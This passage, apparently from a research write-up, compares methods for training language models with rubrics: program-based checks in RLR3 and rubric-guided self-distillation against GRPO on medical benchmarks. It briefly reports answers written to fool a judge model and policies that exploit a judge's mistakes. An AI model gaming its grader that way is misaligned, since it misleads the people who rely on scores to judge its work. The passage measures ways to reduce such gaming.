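Programs reduced false credit in every category, but only modestly. The remaining weakness is the model that extracts the values. When it had access to the correct value, false credit for answers written to fool it rose from 18.0% to 22.4%, so hiding the correct value helped about as much as using programs did.

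The approach also suits some tasks much better than others. Programs could check about 61% of the criteria used to train and test RLR3's judge, because the answer to an image question is often a number, a time or a position. In the warfarin rubric, a program might check a stated dose limit, but not whether the answer explains the bleeding risk. Frontier models still wrote RLR3's rubrics, and the RLR3 paper lists rubric quality as a possible bottleneck.

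### Training without a judge

Rubric-guided self-distillation trains a policy (the student) to match a frozen copy of itself (the teacher) that can see the rubric. It needs no judge during training. Rezaei and colleagues start from the observation that a model's answers score much higher on a rubric when the model can see it. On medical questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 33% from the prompt alone and 78% when it could also see the rubric. The teacher guides the student at every word or word fragment, whereas GRPO gives one score for a whole answer.

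On average, the method matched GRPO with GPT-4o mini as judge, but the average hides a difference between the two medical tests. These are the mean gains over four models, in percentage points:

| Training method | RubricHub medical questions | HealthBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO with GPT-4o mini | 7.1 | 4.8 |
| Self-distillation | 8.8 | 3.4 |

Self-distillation did better than GRPO on machine-written rubrics like those it trained on, but worse on the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench. Much of the HealthBench difference comes from one model, Qwen3-4B, which gained 3.4 points with GRPO and nothing with self-distillation. With so few models, this could be chance, but the student could also be learning habits specific to RubricHub.

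The student also learned only part of what the teacher could do. Qwen2.5-7B gained 11.9 points on the RubricHub medical questions, roughly a quarter of the 45 points it gained from seeing the rubric.

Self-distillation doesn't use a judge, so it can't exploit a judge's mistakes. It may also reduce padding. Qwen2.5-7B reached its best score with answers about half as long as those from GRPO, although the newer Qwen3 models didn't consistently write shorter answers. But the teacher's answers are guided by the rubric, so if the rubric rewards content and doesn't penalize false claims, the student's training has the same gap. The main comparisons use only rubric scores, so they can't show whether readers would prefer the student's answers to the original model's.
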